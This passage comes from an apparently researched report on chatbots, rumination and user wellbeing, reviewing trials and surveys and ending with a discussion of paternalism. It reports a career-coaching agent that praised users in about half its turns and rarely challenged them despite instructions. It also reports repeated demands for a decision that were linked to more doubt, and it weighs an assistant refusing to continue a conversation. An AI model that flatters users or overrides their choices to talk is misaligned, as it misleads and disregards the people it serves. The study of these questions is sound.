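Nepal, Soh and colleagues (2027) did examine them in *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, a conference paper. The team included all four of the trial's authors. They analysed 17,930 messages between the agent and 185 participants. Two people coded a sample of 200 messages, then language models labelled the rest. The codes covered what the agent did, such as praising, challenging or asking for a decision, and how participants talked about their plans.

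The larger study instructed the agent to avoid being "overly agreeable" and to ask gently challenging questions. The agent praised or reassured people in 51.7% of its turns. About 40% of this praise or reassurance was brief, such as "Great", so roughly a third of all turns contained something more substantial. The agent challenged people in 1.2% of turns, and 55% of participants received no challenge in four days. The rate was 1.1% in the first study, where the instructions did not mention challenge, so asking for it seems to have made no difference.

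The praise followed about half of people's messages whether they were exploring options, describing a bad day or typing a few words, and rose to 67% only when they committed to something. This praise differs from the endorsement that Chi and colleagues measured, and Nepal and colleagues could not judge whether a stranger's career choice deserved agreement.

The next table shows how reliable four of the codes were, as measured by kappa. The models' scores are somewhat inflated because they come only from turns on which both people had agreed.

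| Code | Share of turns in the larger study | Agreement between the two people | Model's agreement with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise or reassurance | 51.7% of the agent's | 0.72 | 0.95 |
| Challenge | 1.2% of the agent's | 0.34 | 0.85 |
| Demand for a decision | About 18% of the agent's | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Insight | 8.6% of participants' | 0.54 | 0.50 |

Insight matters most for telling reflection from brooding, and it was the code the models handled worst. Kappa tends to be low for rare codes, because agreement that most turns contain no insight adds little to the score. Corrected for rarity, the human figure rises to 0.76, which corresponds to agreement on 88% of turns. But a model that reaches only 0.50 on the clearer cases would be an unreliable guide to whether a particular user had learned something.

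The definition is also too broad to distinguish Colin from Ruth. Nepal and colleagues counted any conclusion people drew about themselves from experience, so both Ruth's "I've never managed people" and Colin's "I always fall apart in interviews" would count.

Insights mostly came when people talked about their own past. They appeared in 14.6% of participants' turns on the first day and 2.8% on the planning day. A chatbot that hurries a user towards a plan may therefore leave less room for the thinking that produces insight, though the topic also changed from day to day.

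### Pressure to decide

Nepal and colleagues then tested whether the conversations predicted how people fared. They compared eight features of each day's conversation with six measures from that evening's survey and found no reliable link in any of the 48 combinations. They ran 32 more tests across the whole programme, on 107 people, and one result remained significant after correction for the number of tests. People who received more demands for a decision had more doubt about their careers at the end, after adjustment for their initial doubt, age and gender (standardised coefficient 0.25, plausible range 0.14 to 0.36).

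Praise did not predict any outcome. People who received more praise had more doubt afterward, but they had also started with more, and the link disappeared once the analysis accounted for that. The share of the agent's turns that contained praise ranged from 24% to 73% across people, so the analysis would probably have detected a large effect. It could have missed a small one, and it could not compare praise with no praise because everyone received some.

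The form asked for each decision once, while the agent often asked again. In one exchange, the agent asked a participant to choose between seeking advice and applying widely for jobs. When the participant said they wanted to do both, the agent praised that answer and asked which they would realistically try first. The participant replied, roughly, that they guessed they would start with advice.

People avoided deciding in 175 of their 1,145 answers to the agent's demands for a decision. The agent almost always repeated the question, and just over half of those exchanges then ended in a commitment. Coders rated the certainty of these commitments 3.82 out of 5, compared with 4.31 for all the decisions the agent asked for and 4.35 for those people volunteered.

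This fits the idea that pressure produces weaker decisions, but indecision could produce the same pattern. Suppose the agent asks two people to decide ten times each. One answers every time, while the other hesitates three times and gets three more demands. The second person will probably finish with more doubt even if the extra demands had no effect. Adjusting for doubt at the start helps, but it can't account for hesitation that began only when someone looked closely at a plan. But only about one demand in seven was a repeat, so repeats may not explain most of the differences in the number of demands people received.

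The link also fell to 0.13 when the researchers left out the planning day, and in the smaller first study it was 0.10 and not significant. A month later, it had disappeared. The researchers had predicted that people who faced more demands would keep more career options open and feel more torn by other people's advice, but neither prediction held. Career doubt was also an exploratory outcome in the trial. Nepal and colleagues therefore treat pressure as the best-supported explanation rather than an established cause. A good test would randomly assign people to an agent that asks once or one that asks again.

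Until then, the researchers suggest that assistants ask for each decision only once, accept "I'm not sure" as an answer, and avoid praising an option while asking someone to choose it. This seems sensible and easy to try. It would also limit how often an assistant asked Colin "What will you do?" Hearing that question once might help him, but if he heard it every night, he might see it as another standard he had failed to meet.

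The trial did not measure brooding, which differs from doubt about a career. Someone can doubt a plan without dwelling on it, and people who are certain of their plans may still lie awake over a job they lost.

### Whether distress comes first

Surveys of ordinary users cover many more people but provide weaker evidence about cause and effect. Perlis, Gunning and colleagues surveyed 20,847 people in spring 2025 for *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (2026). Of those who used AI at least daily, 32% had at least moderate depressive symptoms, compared with 26% of everyone else. Daily users had 29% higher odds of such symptoms after adjustment for age, income and other characteristics.

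Distress could easily explain the link between daily AI use and depressive symptoms. In the published counts, about 12.5% of people with these symptoms used AI daily, compared with 9.5% of people without them. If three in every hundred depressed people had taken up daily use because they felt low, that would account for the whole unadjusted difference. Perlis and colleagues say their results fit this explanation as well as they fit AI causing depression.

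Other details are also evidence against a simple effect of AI. People who used it several times a day did not have more symptoms than people who used it once a day. Personal use was linked to depression, while use for work or school was not. But "personal" use includes recipes and holiday plans as well as worries.

*Beyond Frequency*, a 2026 survey of Chinese university students, covered the purposes of AI use in more detail. Using AI for chat or companionship was associated with slightly more depressive symptoms (a coefficient of 0.039), but so was using it for programming (0.057) and help with writing (0.060). Programming with AI seems unlikely to be more depressing than confiding in it, so these small associations probably reflect differences between the students who use AI for each purpose, including how distressed they already were.

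Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, studied 1,131 users of Character.AI, a site where people talk to invented characters. Those who mainly wanted companionship reported lower well-being (a coefficient of −0.48). This link was stronger among people who used the site intensively or disclosed more about themselves. Overall, though, intensive use went with higher well-being. Disclosure is what these users' chats most have in common with Colin's, but romantic role-play appeared in 68% of the sessions users donated, so many of the conversations were quite unlike his.

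Here too, loneliness may have come first. People with smaller social networks were more likely to seek companionship on the site, which would fit with their making up for a lack of friends. Stanford's *AI companions may worsen loneliness for vulnerable users* reports that some users felt lonelier after seeking support from chatbots. The study measured use and well-being at the same time, so it could not establish which came first.

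Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia for a year. According to Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, they asked participants every four months about social uses of chatbots, including advice on life decisions, and 26% to 30% reported such use each time.

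Distress seemed to lead people to use chatbots more. Those who felt more emotionally isolated in one survey tended to use chatbots more in the next. Increased use also predicted more isolation four months later, but that result came from a single question about isolation. On a broader measure of social connection, feeling disconnected still predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use did not predict feeling less connected.

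We are more confident that loneliness leads to chatbot use than the reverse, because that link appeared on both measures. The reverse effect may also be real, even though it did not appear on the broader measure, because that measure was more stable and left less change to predict. But something else that develops over several months, such as a worsening relationship, could increase both chatbot use and isolation. Fewer than half of the participants completed all four surveys, and Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory.

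### Assigning people to use a chatbot

Random assignment prevents people's distress from determining how they use a chatbot. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, a study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 981 people use a chatbot for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to type, speak to a neutral voice or speak to an engaging one, and to have personal conversations, non-personal ones or conversations on any subject they liked.

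The researchers detected no significant effect of these conditions on loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot or problematic use. People who chose to use the chatbot more fared worse, whatever their assigned condition. This result has the same weakness as the surveys, because participants chose how much extra time to spend with the chatbot, and lonelier people may have wanted more.

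The first result also doesn't show that chatbots are harmless. Everyone in the trial used one, so it could compare kinds of conversation but not the effects of using a chatbot with those of not using one. Participants only had to talk for about five minutes a day, and someone going over a lost promotion might talk for much longer. If the three kinds of conversation had equal numbers, each had about 327 people, enough to detect a difference of roughly 0.2 standard deviations but too few to detect a smaller one.

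Shi and colleagues report on a 28-day study with OpenAI that also had 981 participants and the same three kinds of conversation. People became more inclined to take personal matters to an AI and less inclined to take them to other people, but only when their conversations had turned personal. In the shorter experiments, five minutes with an AI had a similar effect even on people who had wanted to talk to a human. If Colin's preferences shifted this way, he might message a chatbot on nights when he would have rung his sister. He might then lose the person most likely to tell him that he is repeating himself, though no one has tested this last step.

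A trial with new university students compared conversations with a chatbot to conversations with another student. Petrova (2026), in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*, reports that texting a randomly chosen fellow student every day reduced loneliness over time. According to 404 Media, only the human conversations had a significant effect. Elizabeth Dunn, the trial's senior author, notes in UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* that students have many chances to meet people, so more isolated users might benefit from an AI. The trial gives no sign that the chatbot made students lonelier.

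### Brooding before and after

Searches of preprints, PubMed and the wider web found no study that measured brooding before and after ordinary chatbot use, though one may exist. The larger studies described here measured mood, loneliness, depression, well-being or doubt instead.

*Large Language Model–Based Intervention for Emotion Regulation and Rumination Among University Students* (Fakouri, Khodabakhshi-Koolaee and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing how users fare after talking problems through with a chatbot. Fifteen students worked through eight structured sessions with ChatGPT, and another fifteen received nothing. Rumination in the ChatGPT group fell from 50.7 to 35.8 on the 22-statement questionnaire, where scores run from 22 to 88, and the improvement lasted three months.

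The students took a course on managing rumination, using prompts about challenging negative thoughts and preventing relapse. This is closer to a chatbot built as treatment than to Colin typing whatever is on his mind. The students also knew they were receiving help while the other group was not, which may have affected their answers. Fakouri and colleagues analysed only the total score, so even this study does not show whether brooding fell, reflection fell or both did.

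A larger trial could fill much of this gap with little extra work. The five brooding statements take about a minute to answer, and the four-week trial by Fang and colleagues already surveyed 981 people. A similar trial could add those statements, a few questions about recurring thoughts between chats, and a group that did not use a chatbot. It could then show whether regular conversations about personal problems leave people brooding more or less.

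## Techniques that reduce rumination, and chatbots that use them

Several forms of therapy reduce rumination, mostly by having people practise responding to it differently over a number of weeks. The average reported benefit is moderate and probably somewhat exaggerated. Developers have begun to build these techniques into chatbots and apps. Four such systems had results published in 2026, but researchers measured rumination in only one of them, in a study of 30 students. Some techniques, such as asking what exactly happened, would suit both Colin and Ruth, so an assistant could use them without knowing which of them it was talking to.

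### The average effect of therapy

The broadest estimate comes from *Efficacy of cognitive behavioral therapy in treating repetitive negative thinking*, a 2025 meta-analysis of 55 randomised trials with 4,970 adults who had a mental disorder. Its definition of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) includes mindfulness courses and metacognitive therapy as well as standard CBT.

After CBT, people scored 0.67 standard deviations lower on repetitive negative thinking than control groups (plausible range 0.53 to 0.82). For rumination alone, the difference was 0.55 (0.34 to 0.76). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person who had CBT ruminated less afterwards than about 71% of the control group. Trials that followed people for about four months longer, on average, found a similar overall benefit.

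These figures are probably too high. Small trials reported larger effects than big ones, which often happens when small trials with disappointing results go unpublished. Only nine of the 55 trials had a low risk of bias. The benefit was also smaller when the control group received another treatment or attention instead of a place on a waiting list. Results varied so much that the true effect in a new trial could plausibly range from a very large benefit (1.66) to a slight harm (0.31).

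Treatments that explicitly targeted repetitive negative thinking had a larger effect (0.99) than more general ones (0.56). This is only weak evidence that therapists should tackle rumination directly, because 14 of the 17 targeted treatments were for worry and only one was for rumination. Earlier meta-analyses, which classified treatments differently, found no significant advantage for targeted ones.

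In one of those earlier analyses, of young people, treatments that tried to change how they attended to negative thoughts reduced repetitive thinking by 0.85 standard deviations, while treatments that tried to correct the content of those thoughts reduced it by only 0.13. If that holds for adults, a chatbot that argues with Colin about whether something is wrong with him would help less than one that helps him change what he does when the question comes up.

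### Rumination-focused therapy

Rumination-focused CBT takes that second approach. A standard CBT therapist might have Colin list the evidence for and against "I can't handle things", while a rumination-focused therapist would ask what sets the question off and what happens after he has spent an hour on it. *A parallel-group randomized controlled trial of a culturally adapted, rumination-focused cognitive-behavioral therapy*, a plan for a trial in Japan, sets out the main steps. People track what comes before and after a bout of rumination, learn to recognise its triggers and early signs, and then practise responding differently, for example by thinking concretely or treating themselves with compassion.

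*Rumination-focused cognitive-behavioural therapy for residual depression* (Watkins, Mullan and colleagues, 2011) reports a trial of the therapy with 42 patients who still had symptoms of depression despite taking antidepressants. Half continued with their usual treatment, and the other half also had up to 12 individual sessions of the therapy. The therapists helped patients notice when dwelling on something was useful and when it was not, and coached them in shifting from the unhelpful kind to the useful kind. Patients also recalled times when an activity had completely absorbed them, to bring back a state of mind opposite to rumination.

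Scores on the standard rumination questionnaire fell from 58.5 to 44.5 in the therapy group and from 59.2 to 54.4 in the usual-treatment group, a difference of 0.65 standard deviations. By the end, 62% of the therapy group had recovered from depression, compared with 21% of the usual-treatment group.

The results are impressive, but the trial was small and its comparison was weak. The control patients received far less attention, so regular sessions with any sympathetic therapist might have helped as much. Watkins had devised the therapy, treated some of the patients and supervised the other therapists. The difference in rumination was statistically significant after adjustment for starting scores, but the unadjusted difference had a plausible range of −3.4 to 21.7 points, which includes zero. The patients whose rumination fell most were also those whose depression improved most, but the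 researchers measured both at the same times, so they could not tell which changed first.

Hvenegaard, Moeller and colleagues made a stricter comparison in *Group rumination-focused cognitive-behavioural therapy (CBT) v. group CBT for depression* (2020). They randomly assigned 131 outpatients to 12 group sessions of either rumination-focused or standard CBT. At the end, the rumination-focused groups were less depressed than the standard groups (by 0.38 standard deviations, plausible range 0.03 to 0.73) but did not ruminate less. Six months later, the difference in depression was no longer significant.

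It is odd that a therapy aimed at rumination reduced depression but showed no extra effect on rumination. Standard CBT may reduce rumination just as well. With 131 people, the trial could also have missed a difference smaller than about half a standard deviation, the least it could reliably detect.

### Courses and apps without a therapist in the room

Online courses are closer to what a chatbot could offer. *Reducing Stress and Preventing Depression (RESPOND)* (Cook, Mostazir and Watkins, 2019) describes an earlier trial with 251 school and university students who worried or ruminated a lot. Some took a rumination-focused course in a group, others took it online with written support from a therapist, and the rest received nothing. A year later, questionnaires indicated depression in about 15% of each treated group and 32% of the untreated group. *Evaluating the Effects of a Self-Help Mobile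 Phone App* (Edge, Watkins and colleagues, 2024) reports that both versions also reduced repetitive negative thinking, by 0.53 to 0.89 standard deviations.

Cook and colleagues then tried the online course with 235 British university students, whom they assessed with diagnostic interviews. In much of the course, students make if-then plans, which link a warning sign to a response that they rehearse. Colin's might be "If I start going over the interview in bed, then I'll get up and write down one thing to do tomorrow." One group received written feedback from a therapist after each of the six modules, another took the course without a therapist, and a third received only usual care.

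Over 15 months, 29% of the students with a therapist's support became depressed, compared with 33% of those in usual care. After adjustment for past depression and stress, the supported students' risk was 34% lower, but the plausible range ran from 65% lower to 25% higher. Cook and colleagues conclude that the course can prevent depression, but this result can't establish that. The supported students ruminated less after three months, but the difference was no longer significant once the researchers allowed for missing answers, and it was gone by 15 months. Only 46% completed at least four modules.

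The students without a therapist had similar results, although the trial was too small to test that version properly. This is mildly encouraging for chatbots, since it suggests the exercises may work without a person reading the answers.

The course seemed to help most when students were under a lot of stress. Among the 13% who reported little or no stress, those who took it seemed more likely to become depressed. With so few students in that group, this could easily be chance, but it is a reason not to assume that techniques for reducing rumination are harmless to people who don't need them.

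Edge and colleagues tested a fully automated app on 236 people aged 16 to 24 who worried or ruminated more than average. It taught many of the same exercises in short pieces and asked users to rate their mood and rumination five times a day. After six weeks, the app's users ruminated and worried slightly less than people on a waiting list.

| Trial | Comparison group | Difference in rumination score (range 22 to 88) |
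|---|---|---|
| Individual therapy (Watkins and colleagues) | Usual treatment | 9.2 points lower after six months |
| Group therapy (Hvenegaard and colleagues) | Standard group CBT | No significant difference |
| Online course with a therapist's support (Cook and colleagues) | Usual care | 3.9 points lower after three months, none after 15 |
| Automated app (Edge and colleagues) | Waiting list | 2.9 points lower after six weeks |

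The students in Cook's trial started with lower scores than the patients in the 2011 trial, so they had less room to improve. Still, the app's effect was small even compared with a waiting list, which is some reason to doubt that a chatbot would match individual therapy.

These total scores don't separate brooding from reflection. *The effects of cognitive-behavioural therapy on mood-related ruminative response style*, a 2008 study of 26 depressed adolescents, is unusual in reporting them separately. Adding CBT to medication and usual care reduced brooding but had no significant effect on reflection. That would be the ideal result for an assistant, but a study this small could easily miss a fall in reflection.

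### Practising concrete thinking

Concreteness training applies the research on processing mode. The person goes through an upsetting event in specific detail, including what happened, in what order, and what they could do next, and repeats the exercise until it becomes easier. Colin might go back over one interview answer instead of asking what the whole experience reveals about him.

Watkins and Moberly (2009), in *Concreteness training reduces dysphoria*, taught relaxation to people whose scores had indicated low mood in two consecutive weeks, and also taught some of them concrete thinking. Participants then practised daily with recordings for a week. Those who learned both techniques had a greater improvement in depressive symptoms than those who learned only relaxation, but their greater improvement in rumination was only marginally significant.

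Both groups had a daily exercise they could expect to help, so this was a fairer test than comparing treatment with a waiting list. But it was a pilot study that lasted one week. Concrete thinking is the technique that best fits the difference between Colin and Ruth, but there is little direct evidence that teaching it reduces rumination. Most of its support comes from the short experiments on processing mode and from longer courses that combine it with other exercises.

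### Turning attention elsewhere

Distraction, the simplest technique, means spending a few minutes on something neutral or pleasant that takes up the person's attention. The eight-minute experiments on rumination support it as a way to lift a low mood, but only immediately afterwards. So it makes sense as a break before Colin returns to the problem, but there is little reason to think it would stop his question from coming back.

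Absorption training teaches people to become absorbed in what they are doing, because an activity such as running doesn't distract someone who broods the whole time. *Factorial Designs Help to Understand How Psychological Therapy Works* describes a version for an internet treatment. People compare a memory of being absorbed in a task with a memory of doing something while their mind was elsewhere. They then practise getting into the absorbed state and list activities that produce it. The paper explains how to test absorption training separately from the rest of a treatment, but it does not show how well the training works.

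Metacognitive therapy targets people's beliefs about their own thinking, such as the belief that rumination is uncontrollable or that it will produce an answer. Suppose Colin keeps asking himself whether he deserved the job and believes he can't stop. A therapist might ask him to put the question off until seven the next evening. If he manages to, he has learned that he can postpone his rumination without having to answer the question.

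In mindfulness practice, people notice a thought as it arrives and let it pass without judging or answering it. When Colin thinks "What is wrong with me?", he can treat the question as a passing thought that he doesn't have to answer.

The 2025 meta-analysis does not give a separate estimate for either approach. It includes both among the general treatments, which reduced repetitive negative thinking by 0.56 standard deviations on average. Results for mindfulness varied widely. One trial of mindfulness-based cognitive therapy reported a very large benefit, but a larger trial of a new mindfulness programme was one of only two in the meta-analysis that suggested treatment made people worse. An exercise that an assistant offers as "mindfulness" may therefore not have the average effect.

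### Is it safe to encourage people to explore their feelings?

Many assistants respond to distress by inviting the user to say more about it. The closest evidence on whether this helps comes from studies of expressive writing, in which people write freely about their thoughts and feelings on a painful subject, usually in several short sessions. Nobody replies to the writing, so these studies test the effect of exploring feelings without the sympathy or agreement that a chatbot would add.

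Expressive writing has lowered brooding in some trials, but Sbarra and colleagues found in 2013 that it could impede recovery in recently separated adults. Exploring feelings can therefore help, but it is not a safe default.

One plausible explanation is that an open invitation leaves people to think the way they already do. Ruth would probably write about the budget question, while Colin might spend the time on what is wrong with him, the kind of abstract thinking that did harm in Watkins's experiments. Timing may matter too, because someone who has just lost a marriage may still be in the middle of events they can't yet make sense of. Colin lost his promotion only this week.

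It would be safer for an assistant to keep the invitation but narrow it. A prompt such as "Tell me what happened after they asked about the budget" lets a person talk about something painful while giving them somewhere to start and a natural place to stop. This is an inference from research on concrete thinking, and researchers would need to compare the two invitations directly to confirm it.

### A chatbot for breakups

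Menzel, Schimpf and Bohné (2026), in *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?*, tested a chatbot that holds a single conversation of about 20 minutes with each user. It asks what happened, looks for a painful belief such as "I'm not good enough", examines the evidence for that belief and suggests other explanations. It then asks what now seems different.

The developers divided the conversation into four phases and gave the model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, only the instructions for the current phase. They avoided one long set of instructions because a model told both to comfort people and to challenge them tends to only comfort them. A second call to the model checked whether the user had reached certain milestones, such as considering another interpretation. This approach may be better at getting a chatbot to challenge people than the single instruction that had no visible effect in the career-reflection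 trial.

The researchers randomly assigned 254 adults to the chatbot or to surveys alone. Among the 171 who answered again a week later, distress about the breakup fell by 9.2 points in the chatbot group and 3.7 points in the survey group, a difference of 0.70 standard deviations. After about a month the difference had shrunk to 0.26, mainly because the survey group kept improving. The chatbot may therefore have helped by speeding up a recovery that would have happened anyway.

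The trial can't show that examining beliefs caused the benefit. The survey group had no conversation, so the benefit could have come from telling the story or from receiving attention. The chatbot group also saw a "recovery score" that the others did not. A third of participants did not answer after a week, and if people the chatbot hadn't helped were more likely to drop out, the benefit would look too large.

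Participants who reported a sudden insight after the session improved more. Menzel and colleagues estimate that insight accounted for about a third of the chatbot's effect. But feeling better can make a thought seem more insightful, and a sense of insight was a poor guide in the older experiments on rumination. The researchers did not measure rumination about the breakup.

The trial also doesn't resolve the worry raised by Sbarra's study. Participants' relationships had ended nearly 18 months earlier on average, and almost a third had a new partner.

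### Three other systems

Fakouri and colleagues measured rumination in their eight-session ChatGPT programme and reported a fall of about 15 points. This is similar to the fall among patients in the 2011 trial of individual therapy, which is a reason for caution. Fakouri and colleagues say that their study does not qualify as a randomised trial. Of the 144 students they assessed, 51 declined to take part, so the 30 who remained were probably keener on AI than most.

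The programme gave students prompts to send to ChatGPT. Some follow the techniques closely, such as a request for help with a plan to prevent rumination from returning. Others are riskier. In one, for example, the student names a feeling and asks for help finding the reason for it, which resembles the "Why did you feel this way?" that Watkins used to produce harmful thinking. Because the students did all parts of the programme together, nobody can tell which prompts helped.

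*Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, 2026) compared a therapy chatbot with a general one, which the other trials did not do. The three-week trial included 147 people. One group used a chatbot built on solution-focused therapy, which identifies a problem and then helps the person find a small step that would improve it. A second group talked to ordinary ChatGPT about whatever was bothering them, and a third only answered surveys.

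Both chatbot groups improved more than the survey group on one measure of depression, by 0.47 standard deviations with the therapeutic chatbot and 0.44 with ChatGPT. Neither group improved significantly more on a second measure of depression, or on anxiety or well-being. The two chatbots did not differ on any of these measures, but more people completed all nine conversations with ChatGPT (62%) than with the therapeutic chatbot (39%).

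This result casts doubt on claims that a chatbot works because of the therapy built into it, but does not rule them out, because a trial of this size would probably miss an advantage of less than about half a standard deviation. Kuta also did not measure rumination, and two chatbots that lift mood equally could have quite different effects on how often a worry returns.

In *Breaking Negative Cycles*, Kim, Shim and colleagues (2026) built a system that uses written prompts rather than conversation to help people turn regrets into plans. For 15 days, twenty people recorded spoken entries about a recurring regret or wish. Every five days they reviewed their entries, imagined how things might have gone differently, and made if-then plans for next time.

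Half of the participants had only minimal instructions. The other half answered more detailed prompts about when they could have changed the outcome, for instance by avoiding the situation, shifting their attention or interpreting events differently. Both groups became better at noticing when a way of coping wasn't working and changing it, but the study had no untreated group, so the researchers can't attribute the improvement to the system. The group with detailed prompts made about twice as many plans as the other group and carried out roughly one more in each five-day period.

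This is useful evidence, because ruminators often fail to carry out their plans. But a researcher ran the planning sessions by video, and Kim and colleagues included only people whose problem was at least moderately within their control. A widow asked to imagine "what if" about her husband's last week, which she can no longer change, might only find new things to regret.

| System | Compared with | Main result | Rumination measured? |
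|---|---|---|---|
| Breakup chatbot | Surveys only | Less distress about the breakup | No |
| ChatGPT programme | No treatment | Less rumination | Yes, but only the total score |
| Solution-focused chatbot | ChatGPT, and surveys only | No better than ChatGPT | No |
| What-if planning | The same system with fewer prompts | More plans carried out | No |

### Answering Colin on Friday

Colin's third message reads, "It still hurts. I keep wishing the interview had gone better. I should be a manager by now. Why can't I handle things?" An assistant could use several of these techniques in one short conversation. No trial has tested this sequence, and the therapies rely on weeks of practice, so it is an illustration of how the techniques fit together, not a treatment.

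The assistant might begin by soothing Colin with "I'm sorry, that sounds like a painful week." This acknowledges how he feels without agreeing that he can't handle things or arguing with him about it.

Next it could ask, "When did you start going over it tonight, and how have you felt since?" This is functional analysis, the step in rumination-focused CBT where people examine what triggers the thinking and what it leads to. Suppose Colin answers that it began when he saw his colleague's announcement online, and that after an hour he feels worse and has decided nothing. He has now described the harm himself, without having to be told that he is ruminating.

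The assistant then moves to concrete thinking by asking, "Which moment in the interview do you most wish had gone differently?" Colin may say that the interviewers asked about a disagreement in his team and he talked for five minutes without answering. He has now replaced a vague wish with a specific event and narrowed "Why can't I handle things?" to a question about one answer.

The assistant can then help him solve the problem by asking, "Is there anything you'd want to do about that answer?" He might decide to ask the panel for feedback or prepare an example for next time. The assistant should ask only once and accept "I don't know", because repeated demands for a decision were associated with more doubt in the career-reflection trial.

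An if-then plan would prepare Colin for the next time the question comes back. He could settle on "If I see something about the new job and start asking what's wrong with me, then I'll write down one thing I'd say differently and close the laptop." The plan works only if he has chosen the response himself and is likely to do it.

Finally, the assistant could ask whether there is anything absorbing he could do for the rest of the evening. This borrows from absorption training and gives the conversation a way to end. If he mentions cooking, the assistant can wish him a good dinner without asking another question about the interview.

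If Colin answers the question about the interview with "All of it, I was useless", asking for more detail could feel like an interrogation. The assistant might ask a smaller question, such as what they asked him first, or go straight to the absorbing activity. If he says that the firm has passed over everyone his age, the assistant should ask for dates and names from other decisions, which would be more relevant than one bad answer.

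### What happens if the assistant is wrong

Suppose the assistant sent the same replies to Ruth. She could say at once which moment she regretted and what she planned to do, so the question about the interview would take her a few seconds to answer and might help. The question about how she has felt since would be slightly beside the point. But suggesting that she put the matter aside could interrupt her while she was working out what went wrong.

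The techniques therefore differ in how much they depend on correct detection. The table gives a judgement based on what each technique involves, because none of these trials tested whether a technique disrupts useful reflection.

| Technique | Likely cost to someone who is reflecting | Does it depend on correct detection? |
|---|---|---|
| Asking what happened, or what comes next | Small, if the question fits the problem | Little |
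| Offering an if-then plan | Small, if the person can decline | Little |
| Asking what sets the thinking off and where it leads | Some irritation | Somewhat |
| Suggesting distraction or absorption | An interrupted train of thought | Yes |
| Challenging a belief | Doubt about a belief that may be true | Yes |
| Metacognitive exercises, such as postponing the thinking | A useful question put off as if it were a symptom | Yes |

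The breakup chatbot shows how a fixed procedure can go wrong. Under its instructions, the model "MUST identify at least one core limiting belief" before the conversation can move on. That suits someone who believes they will never recover. But if a similar chatbot talked to Ruth, it would have to find a limiting belief in "I've never managed people", which is true and is the reason for her plan. Some participants found the breakup chatbot's directness uncomfortable, though others valued it.

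Open-ended exploration carries the opposite risk. It would probably do Ruth no harm, but if the assistant mistakes Colin for someone like her and keeps inviting him to look deeper, he may spend another evening brooding. Asking about one specific moment is less likely to go wrong with either of them. It still won't suit everyone. A grieving person may want company more than a question, and the man who fears he hit a cyclist could use every detail of the drive home to keep checking whether he did.

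## When stepping in is paternalistic

Suppose the assistant decides on Friday that Colin has gone over the promotion enough, and refuses to discuss the interview again. Even if it is right, he didn't ask it to protect him from his own thoughts. Philosophers call this paternalism, and better trials alone can't settle when a chatbot should be allowed to interfere this way.

### What counts as paternalism

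In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, Gerald Dworkin defines paternalism as interfering with someone's liberty or autonomy without their consent, and only because one believes it will do them good.

A chatbot's question isn't paternalistic if the user can ignore it, because it doesn't interfere with their liberty. Cutting a user off after 20 minutes isn't paternalistic if they asked for that limit beforehand, because they consented to it. A company that ends long chats to save money isn't being paternalistic either, because it isn't acting for the user's good.

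Refusing to continue a conversation is harder to classify. Dworkin describes a father who distrusts one child's handling of money and leaves that child's inheritance to a sibling to manage. The child had no legal claim to the money, so it is unclear whether the father restricted anyone's freedom. Colin has no right to a chatbot's replies either, and he can open a different chatbot. But we would count it as paternalism when a service invites people to discuss anything and then refuses to continue halfway through a painful subject, because it takes away something they had reason to rely on.

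Secret steering can be paternalistic too. If the assistant kept turning the conversation to cooking without saying why, Colin would still be free to talk about the interview, but he would have no chance to object. Openly suggesting that he stop may therefore respect him more than tactfully changing the subject.

Hard and soft paternalism differ over what to do when someone chooses freely. Dworkin uses John Stuart Mill's example of a man about to cross a damaged bridge, whom nobody can warn because he speaks another language. A soft paternalist would hold him back only long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage. A hard paternalist would sometimes stop him even if he knew.

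Joel Feinberg defended the soft view in his book *Harm to Self*. Arneson writes in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* that Feinberg thought a choice deserves protection if it is "voluntary enough". Coercion, factual mistakes, poor reasoning and emotional states that hinder clear thinking all make a choice less voluntary. The more serious and irreversible the possible harm, the more voluntary the choice has to be.

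It is unclear how voluntary Colin's brooding is. He may be unable to stop the thoughts, but he does choose to open the chat and write. If feeling low made that choice involuntary, almost no sad person could freely choose what to talk about. An evening of brooding is also a small and mostly reversible harm, so on Feinberg's view his choice need not be very voluntary to deserve respect.

*Mill versus Paternalism* (Arneson, 1980) quotes Feinberg's conclusion that the state may prevent people from harming themselves only when their conduct is substantially nonvoluntary, or temporarily, to find out whether it is. Feinberg was writing about criminal law, and a chatbot company can't imprison anyone, but his view still suggests a sensible first step. The assistant could ask Colin, "Do you want to keep going over this, or is it hard to stop?" and accept his answer.

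Dworkin also distinguishes interfering with people's means from interfering with their ends. If Colin wants to know why he lost the promotion, and brooding is making that harder to work out, the assistant would serve his aim by asking a different question. If he just wants to be miserable for an evening, pushing him towards a plan would replace his aim with the assistant's.

### The argument for stepping in

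The case for a strong intervention, such as ending the conversation, depends on five premises:

1. The assistant has judged the user's thinking correctly.
2. Continuing would harm the user.
3. The intervention would help.
4. The user would endorse it.
5. No milder step would do.

If each of the five premises had an 80% chance of being true given that the earlier ones were, there would be only about a one-in-three chance that all five were true.

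Correct judgement is already a demanding requirement, because even a fairly accurate detector would wrongly flag many people like Ruth.

Whether continuing the chat would harm Colin depends on what he would do instead. Continuing might be worse than closing the laptop and cooking dinner, but if he would otherwise lie in bed asking himself the same question, ending the chat would only leave him alone with it. The research on brooding compares people who brood more with people who brood less, so it doesn't show whether brooding with a chatbot is worse than brooding without one.

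We also have little reason to assume that stopping him would help. The therapies that reduce rumination have people practise for weeks, which is very different from a chatbot going silent. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) describes someone who had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with an AI companion over more than a year. After an update made the companion colder and more distant, the user felt rejected and felt something like grief, despite knowing it wasn't human. This is one person's account, and Colin is far less attached to his chatbot, but it shows that a chatbot can hurt a user by withdrawing.

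### Would the user agree to it?

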